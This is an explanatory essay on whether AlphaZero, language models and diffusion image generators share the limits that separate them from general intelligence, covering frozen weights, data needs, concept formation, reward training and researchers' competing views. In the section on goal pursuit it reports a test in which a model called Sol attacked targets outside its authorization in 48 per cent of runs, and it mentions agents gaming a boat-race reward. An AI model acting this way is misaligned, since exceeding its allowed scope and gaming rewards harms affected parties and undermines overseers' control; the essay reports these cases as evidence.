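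In November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that they had given a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded answers and the means to run itself. The model found weights to edit by reasoning about its mistakes, without gradient descent. The edit raised its accuracy on 490 problems it had not seen by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. In a separate test, the model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7 to 70 per cent. The smallest model in the study, with 2 billion weights, made no edit.

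This shows that a model can make a lasting improvement to itself after training. But each new edit replaced the previous one, so the model didn't build up lessons as a person does over a career. It also needed someone to supply correct answers.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that models that learn by updating their weights as they work may be closer than most people assume. None of the methods in that research yet lets a model work at a job for a year and get much better at it without losing anything. But they do suggest that frozen weights are more a decision about how to run a system than a limit on what it could become.

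Frozen weights meet the three-part test better than any property considered so far. All three systems have them, if AlphaZero means the finished player and not the program that trained it. A new rule about when the weights may change also counts as a new design, though possibly one that takes little work. It is less clear that a general intelligence would have to lack frozen weights. The working definition requires a system to learn, and if Byrnes is wrong about notes, a system could learn without changing the weights it was released with.

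### How much experience does each system need?

The next table compares the training of four systems with a person's experience. The human figures are rough estimates based on a chess player who plays ten games a day for 20 years, a StarCraft professional who practises ten hours a day for ten years, a child who hears or reads 100 million words by age 13, and someone who glances three times a second, 16 hours a day, until age 20.

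| System | Training experience | A person's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, 2017) | 44 million games | 73,000 games | 600 |
| AlphaStar (the strategy game StarCraft II, 2019) | Up to 200 years of play for each agent | 4 years of play | 50 |
| Qwen3 (language, 2025) | 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words | 100 million words | 270,000 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (images, 2026) | 11 to 22 billion pictures in the first stage, counting repeats | 1.3 billion glances | 10 to 20 |

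AlphaStar also learned to imitate the moves in recorded human games before it started playing, so its 200 years of play don't include everything it learned from. Most leading developers no longer publish how much text they train on, so the table uses an open model from 2025.

The ratios differ so much that "needs vast data" hardly describes a single property. The language model's ratio is by far the largest, but Qwen3 learned over a hundred languages and a good part of what people have written in them, which no 13-year-old has done. The image generator's ratio is surprisingly small. It would be larger if a person's near-identical views of the same kitchen were counted only once. A person can also often recognize a new animal after seeing one or two examples. But people start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's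 measure.

The reasons for needing so much data differ too. AlphaZero needed millions of games largely because each game's result was a single number. Its descendants have greatly reduced this need. In 2021 EfficientZero, a system based on MuZero, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours and slightly exceeded the human tester's level in the median game. It used a learned model and search to get more training from each moment of play, so it was still the same general kind of system.

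The best-known attempt to train language models on less data is the BabyLM Challenge, which limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, to match what a child might hear. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski said that entrants had reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learned from roughly 7 billion words. They did this with some changes to the transformer and more passes through the same text. Demski said the results changed his mind. He had thought this impossible because he believed that transformers had to memorize many cases where a person learns one general rule.

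Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is far below the models people were arguing about. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, and speculated that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher on the same amount of text. The BabyLM results do show that language models use so much data partly because it was easy to get. While the web still had unused text, developers had little reason to make models learn more from each page.

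These figures all describe training, and learning within a task can take far less data. A language model that needed trillions of words to become competent may then learn the rules of a new game from one paragraph or a few moves. People are similar to a lesser degree, since years of slow learning in childhood make quick learning possible later. AlphaZero has no comparable ability because it carries nothing over from one game to the next.

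The need for vast data is therefore a poor way to set all three systems apart from general intelligence. Removing it may not require a new design, its causes differ across the three systems, and within a task it hardly applies to the best language models. A slow learner could also count as a general intelligence under the working definition, although Chollet would disagree.

### Where do the concepts come from?

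Benson-Tilsen thinks how a system gets its concepts matters more than counts of words and games. A child forms the idea of a chair mostly on their own, from seeing and sitting on chairs, and later attaches the word "chair" to it. He calls this getting an idea "originarily", meaning that the child didn't copy it, even if other people already had it. In his view, text and image generators take their concepts from data produced by people who had already formed them.

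He sets out the argument more fully in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. A language model can combine its concepts in new ways, but the concepts are fixed and partial, and don't adapt to a new situation as a person's do. More training adds more partial concepts, each of which takes a great deal of data. Continual training of the same kind would therefore not help, because the problem is how the model learns rather than when it stops learning.

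He argues that people overlook this because they judge models by an inference that works for humans. Someone who talks sensibly about an abstract area of mathematics almost certainly has a feel for it and could recognize the same structure elsewhere. A model can write the same sentences without that ability. It also couldn't learn the ability by reading, because people publish their results and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them.

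This charge doesn't fit AlphaZero, which seems to have found chess concepts of its own. AlphaZero learned through self-play, which some people expect to lead to AGI because it provides endless data of rising difficulty. Benson-Tilsen replies that playing a game against a copy of oneself is a limited version of what evolution and playing children do. Children at play invent the game as well as the moves. He adds that a useful instance of a method may have little of the method's full power.

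His view could support the one-family claim only if both charges come from the same fault, perhaps the lack of a rich enough process for forming concepts. He believes something like this is missing but doesn't claim to know what it is, so it's hard to check whether all three systems lack it.

Demski agreed in 2025 that language models did badly on new problems. When he discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model, it worked as an excellent interactive textbook until he asked it to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. Its proofs of new theorems tended to contain a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. He suspected this was partly because training rewards giving an answer more than admitting failure.

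Demski disagreed that the models could not form concepts. In one experiment, researchers trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen objected that the model already had the parts and had only connected them to a name. Demski thought critics could keep making this kind of objection forever, because they can always define creativity as whatever AI has not yet done. He expected that larger models would generalize better, and that proving harder theorems would require models to invent abstractions as they reason.

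He also argued that AI might not need this kind of creativity to speed up AI research, since it could do the laborious parts and leave people free to find the ideas. Benson-Tilsen accepted there would be some speed-up but doubted it would more than double the pace of progress towards AGI. He thought most researchers have at most one important idea in their lifetime.

Mathematics has since provided a good test of their disagreement. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that came from the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as with the primes. Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers in such a set are large, the sum of 1/(n log n) over every n in the set can't be much more than 1. The best upper bound proved before the 2026 paper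 was about 1.399.

The new method starts from a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or prime power. From 12, it goes to 6 with probability log 2 / log 12, or 0.28, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3 / log 12, or 0.44. Every number on such a path divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The chance that a path meets the set is therefore at most 1, and the team used this to derive the limit Erdős had expected.

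Random paths and the weights used for the probabilities were both well known, but mathematicians seem to have missed the combination since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. The team, which includes Terence Tao, used it to prove a second conjecture from 1966, to prove a corrected version of another that specialists had regarded as central to the area, and to shorten an existing proof. Other people built on an idea that a language model had produced, as one would expect if the idea was a useful concept and not just a correct answer.

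Benson-Tilsen could still call it a new connection between old concepts. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from August 2026, takes a middle view of the AI results up to then. None of them had needed an extensive new theory, but the essay counts seeing an unexpected connection between subjects as a form of creativity. By that standard, the claim that language models only return what is "in the data" was too strong, and Demski's "a little bit creative" was more accurate. It is still unknown whether a model can build something as large as linear algebra from nothing.

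Producing the idea did not change GPT-5.4 Pro's weights. Mathematicians checked the idea, worked out what else it could prove and wrote it up. Later models can learn it from their paper.

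## Should the line be drawn by how a system learns?

Some of the best-known AI researchers reject grouping AlphaZero, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion together. They think the important boundary is between current methods that lead towards general intelligence and those that don't, but they disagree about which methods do.

### Learning from people or from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, divide systems by what they learn from. Language models and image generators learn from things people have made, while AlphaZero learned from the results of its own actions. On this view, AlphaZero was a narrow, early example of the right method, and a pretrained model uses a different method, however broad its knowledge.

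Their best evidence comes from Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 started by imitating the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and his team reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the older program by 100 games to 0 after three days and 4.9 million games against itself.

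The two programs also had different networks and searches, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data. In a second experiment, which came closer to doing so, the team trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves of human experts. The copy, which had learned the experts' mistakes along with their skill, predicted their moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within a day.

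Sutton sets out the wider argument in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He thinks language models are both a good and a bad example of this. They learned from the internet and improved enormously with scale, but the internet is finite, so he expects their dependence on it to hold them back.

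Developers hope to get past this limit with synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. No person knows how to fly that way, so nobody could write the correct training examples, but a drone could learn from its own flights.

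The interviewers objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations by comparing them with real roads, and asked why the car shouldn't do this itself. The interviewers also pointed out that people learn mathematics at school. Sutton answered that school is a small and recent part of human learning. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say the word.

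Learning from experience doesn't by itself make a system learn quickly. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, which is hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles.

Sutton also told his interviewers that no AI system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but MuZero did. Javed's narrower claim, about systems that discover their own abstractions, is easier to defend. Each step in MuZero's model is a single move, whereas a person planning a trip can treat a whole flight as one step.

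Both men have started companies to test their view. Silver left DeepMind and raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. It has no product yet. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. AlphaGo Zero had perfect rules, quick games and a clear winner, and neither company has yet shown that learning from experience works without them.

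### Predicting raw data or abstract states

LeCun draws his line between systems that predict raw data, such as words or pixels, and systems that predict a more abstract description. This puts language models and image generators on the same side. He argues that much raw data is unpredictable and unimportant. Someone watching a car approach a junction can predict that it will stop, but not how the leaves on a nearby tree will move. A network that has to predict every pixel must use some of its capacity to predict the leaves.

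His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. A second, the predictor, uses them to predict the numbers that an encoder gives for a hidden part:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) |

The network never has to draw the hidden part, so the encoder can omit the leaves. But if the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the prediction would always be right and the loss would be 0, even though the network had learned nothing. To prevent this, encoder′ is a slowly changing average of the encoder's past versions, and gradient descent doesn't adjust it directly.

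Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested this design on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The team trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the effects of the arm's movements. Given a photograph of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, as measured by the encoder's numbers. It makes one movement, then repeats the process with a new camera image.

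The team tested it in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. On average, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot system that had learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box.

A second comparison is more directly relevant to LeCun's division. The team also trained Cosmos, a diffusion video generator from NVIDIA, on robot recordings and gave it the same kind of planning task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial in the laboratory where the team compared the two.

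These were short tasks, and the team had to supply photographs of both the intermediate and final stages. The results also depended on the camera's position. Meta's follow-up, *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026), raised the robot's grasping success rate by about 20 percentage points. Another follow-up, *VL-JEPA* (2025), extended the idea to language by predicting a list of numbers that represents a caption's meaning instead of predicting its words. It did better than an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same vision network, and had half as many weights to train.

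LeCun's design therefore has advantages, especially in speed, but it is harder to show that the approach on the other side of his line is a dead end. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds inside a world model that generated video, and the Othello network built an abstract picture of the board although it was trained only to predict raw moves. LeCun also used to argue that left-to-right writing must fail on long answers because errors add up. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, the chance that 10,000 tokens contain no such error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Today's models reason at that length and often reach the right answer because they can notice and correct mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for.

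MuZero belongs on LeCun's side of the line because of its hidden states. AlphaZero is harder to place because it planned with rules people had programmed. LeCun has since left Meta, and his company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build world models that can predict the effects of actions in general.

### Neural or partly symbolic

Marcus thinks the important question is whether a system can work with explicit rules and symbols. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators. His best-known illustration, from the 1990s, is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, the network answers 1110, while a person who had seen 0110 copied as 0110 would answer 1111.

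This happened because the last input was 0 in every training example. The slope for each weight leading from that input was therefore also 0, so gradient descent never adjusted those weights. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to give 0 there. A program with the rule "output = input" would copy any number.

If systems are divided by how they learn, AlphaZero is a hybrid of learned and built-in parts. Marcus pointed out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that its makers had built in the rules of the game and a tree search. Without the rules and the search, it would be a network that predicts good moves.

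Much of the progress since then has also combined networks with symbolic tools. For example, language models write and run programs and work inside harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness built by Nvidia, a result well above the model's official score. In May, Marcus (2026) called the use of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call such combinations the most promising path to robust reasoning and reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs.

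Sutton and LeCun both disagree. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and LeCun has called the symbolic approach "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the games in ARC-AGI-3, using symbols that nobody had programmed. Marcus can cite this as support for his claim that intelligence needs symbols, and Sutton can cite it for his claim that people shouldn't supply them. They still disagree about whether engineers have to build symbolic machinery into a system or whether training can produce it. If training can, then "neural" and "symbolic" describe two ways one network can work rather than two kinds of design.

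Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, makes a related argument about new ideas. He says people keep revising their concepts and the links between them, while a trained model can only recombine the concepts it has. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. More data and weights make the holes smaller, but "it's still a net". His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million to join language models to a symbolic system whose concepts can change.

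The company reports as an early success that its system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing for a material that had to be strong, flexible and light. When Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, though they admitted they weren't qualified to judge it. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so the example isn't evidence that either system had a new idea.

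The table shows how the four dividing properties apply to the three original systems.

| Who | Dividing property | AlphaZero | Language model, pretrained only | Diffusion image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Silver | Learns from its own experience | Yes, in training | No | No |
| LeCun | Plans with predictions of abstract states | Plans, but with given rules | No | No |
| Marcus | Uses explicit rules or symbols | Yes, in its search | No, unless it has tools | No |
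| Cao | Can add new concepts after training | No | No | No |

The first three properties set AlphaZero at least partly apart from the other two systems, but Cao's property does not, because AlphaZero's moves and rules are as fixed as a language model's weights. His complaint is a version of the argument about frozen weights, so it fits the one-family claim better than he suggests.

### What each stage of training makes possible

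Developers now train most language models with rewards after pretraining. A model that tries to solve a problem and learns from the result is learning from experience, so this training blurs Sutton and Silver's division. How much this matters depends on whether rewards can take a model beyond what it learned from people.

In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school child, GPT-3 like a secondary-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the training data came from humans. Demski accepted that this defeated his first argument and replaced it with an account of the ceiling at each stage.

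- Pretraining can at best reach whatever people can produce a lot of data for.
- Human feedback raises the ceiling to what people can recognize as good.
- Verifiable rewards raise it again, because a program can check answers that no person could have written or judged.

He imagined two further limits. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge would contain everything that follows from what people already know. The "inductive closure" would add every general rule someone could infer from the known cases, then everything that follows from those rules, and so on.

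Learning by imitation doesn't always limit a system to the level of the players it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes. This works only if the mistakes differ. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

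A listener to the debate objected more broadly that Demski could answer each fault critics found in language models, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that developers can fail and retry as often as they like, and that the models only need to become good enough to help find and fix faults. Benson-Tilsen wanted a reason to expect that success on familiar tasks would carry over to truly new ones. A method's ceiling is how far it could go, which doesn't guarantee that training will get it there.

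### Do verifiable rewards add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that rewards raise the ceiling. The team compared models before and after reward training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

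1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before reward training, a model solves A in 30 per cent of attempts and B in 1 per cent. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts *k* | Before reward training (per cent) | After reward training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 53 | 50 |
| 256 | 96 | 50 |

The real models showed the same pattern. Reward training improved results on a single attempt, but the original models overtook the trained ones when both were given enough attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original model could solve 23, and the trained version could solve 19 of those and no others.

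Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Training a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions did add new abilities. These results count against the idea that verifiable rewards have turned language models into learners like AlphaZero.

One reply is that the test can reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the reward-trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems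 at every number of attempts. The study used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends partly on that model's accuracy.

In *ProRL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained for longer, giving a model with 1.5 billion weights more than 2,000 steps of reward training on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts, a pattern Yue and colleagues had also found.

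*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) controlled what the model knew beforehand. The team invented functions that alter a string of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for working out the result of applying two functions in a row. The model then solved some problems with longer chains than it had practised. Training on correct examples of the same two-function problems, without reinforcement learning, did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model to combine functions it already knew.

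In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) helped to explain the conflict. They built artificial reasoning problems so that they could control everything a small model had seen. Rewards extended the model's abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for it, but added little when it could already solve them or when pretraining had given it nothing to build on. The other Yue's team had mostly tested short training runs on familiar kinds of mathematics, where one would expect the smallest effect.

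It is also hard to say when an ability is "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance that it writes the whole proof is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. If training raises each probability to 0.999, the chance rises to 37 per cent. One could describe this as making an existing ability more reliable, but nobody would have seen the ability before training. AlphaZero's untrained network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, including all the moves of a perfect game, and self-play only changed the probabilities.

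Reward-trained language models therefore do not fit cleanly on either side of the division between human data and experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton themselves gave DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience, though it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people before generating 100 million more by reinforcement learning. The remaining differences are that most of a language model's knowledge still comes from human data and that its rewards come mainly from tasks with answers that a program can check.

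Checking also matters during use, because even a rare success is valuable if a program can recognize it. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra was the only model to solve any of the 68 open problems in one mathematics test. It solved two, with computer-checked proofs, at up to $300 an attempt. Without such a check, the user has to rely on the first answer, so it matters little how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

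### Does pursuing goals set agents apart?

Sutton also separates AlphaZero from language models by whether the system has a goal, which he considers central to intelligence. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next. AlphaZero chose its moves to win, whereas a pretrained language model or an image generator produces something that resembles its training data.

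This difference was clear in 2022. It is much less clear today because companies now run language models as agents, which take an action, receive the result and decide what to do next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work done on a computer, and spent about 40 minutes on each task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

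A system can complete a long task by following a familiar routine, so success alone is weak evidence that it pursues a goal. Finding another route when the usual one is blocked is better evidence. OpenAI ran a similar test, in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could exceed the limits they had been given. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, a model called Sol attacked something outside the authorized target 48 per cent of the time, while another model, Astra, never did. Sol's behaviour is hard to describe as mere text prediction, since it kept working towards a result by means that its instructions ruled out. Astra's behaviour shows that training can change how far a model will go to get a result.

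The systems also get their goals from different places. AlphaZero had one goal, fixed by its reward. A language model takes most of its goals from the user's request, so they can change from one conversation to the next. Adam Marblestone, who used to work at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that models which learn from human text also pick up roughly normal human values, and that systems trained purely on rewards don't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat race drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

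Image generators remain on the other side of this line. Developers can train them on rewards and describe each denoising step as an action, but those actions affect only the picture, and nothing outside it responds before the picture is finished. Language models can be on either side. The same model is a generator when someone asks it for a poem, and an agent when a harness lets it use a computer and returns the results. Whether a system pursues goals therefore depends at least as much on how it is run as on what kind of system it is.

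### What sceptics think now

Many researchers have doubted that the current approach leads to AGI, wherever they would draw the line. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

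The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time. It is weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, because the answer depends on what counts as scaling. Someone who expected larger pretraining runs to fail could have been right even if reward training, written reasoning and better harnesses succeed. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, similarly described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

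In 2024, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the whole industry had concentrated on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, but it is not his latest assessment.

Chollet had begun to change his mind by the end of 2024. Willison (2024) quotes his reaction to OpenAI's o3, a model trained with rewards to reason before answering. o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Over the previous four years, larger GPT models had raised the score only from 0 to 5 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, but Chollet still thought it could adapt to new tasks in a way that no GPT model had.

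In the summary of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, François Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his alternative, which is systems that develop their own solutions to new problems, much as a programmer does. According to Pixel Magazine, after Astra's results in September 2026 he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. He can consistently hold that pretraining alone was not enough and that the systems built on top of it are advancing quickly.

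Other sceptics have changed their views less. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wanted to know how reliably Astra could build symbolic models outside such games. He expected it to do best where a program can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

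By November, more people had shortened their forecasts, this time in response to a report from the evaluation group METR on how AI is speeding up AI research. Patel argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job would delay AGI, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found that many people remained unconvinced.
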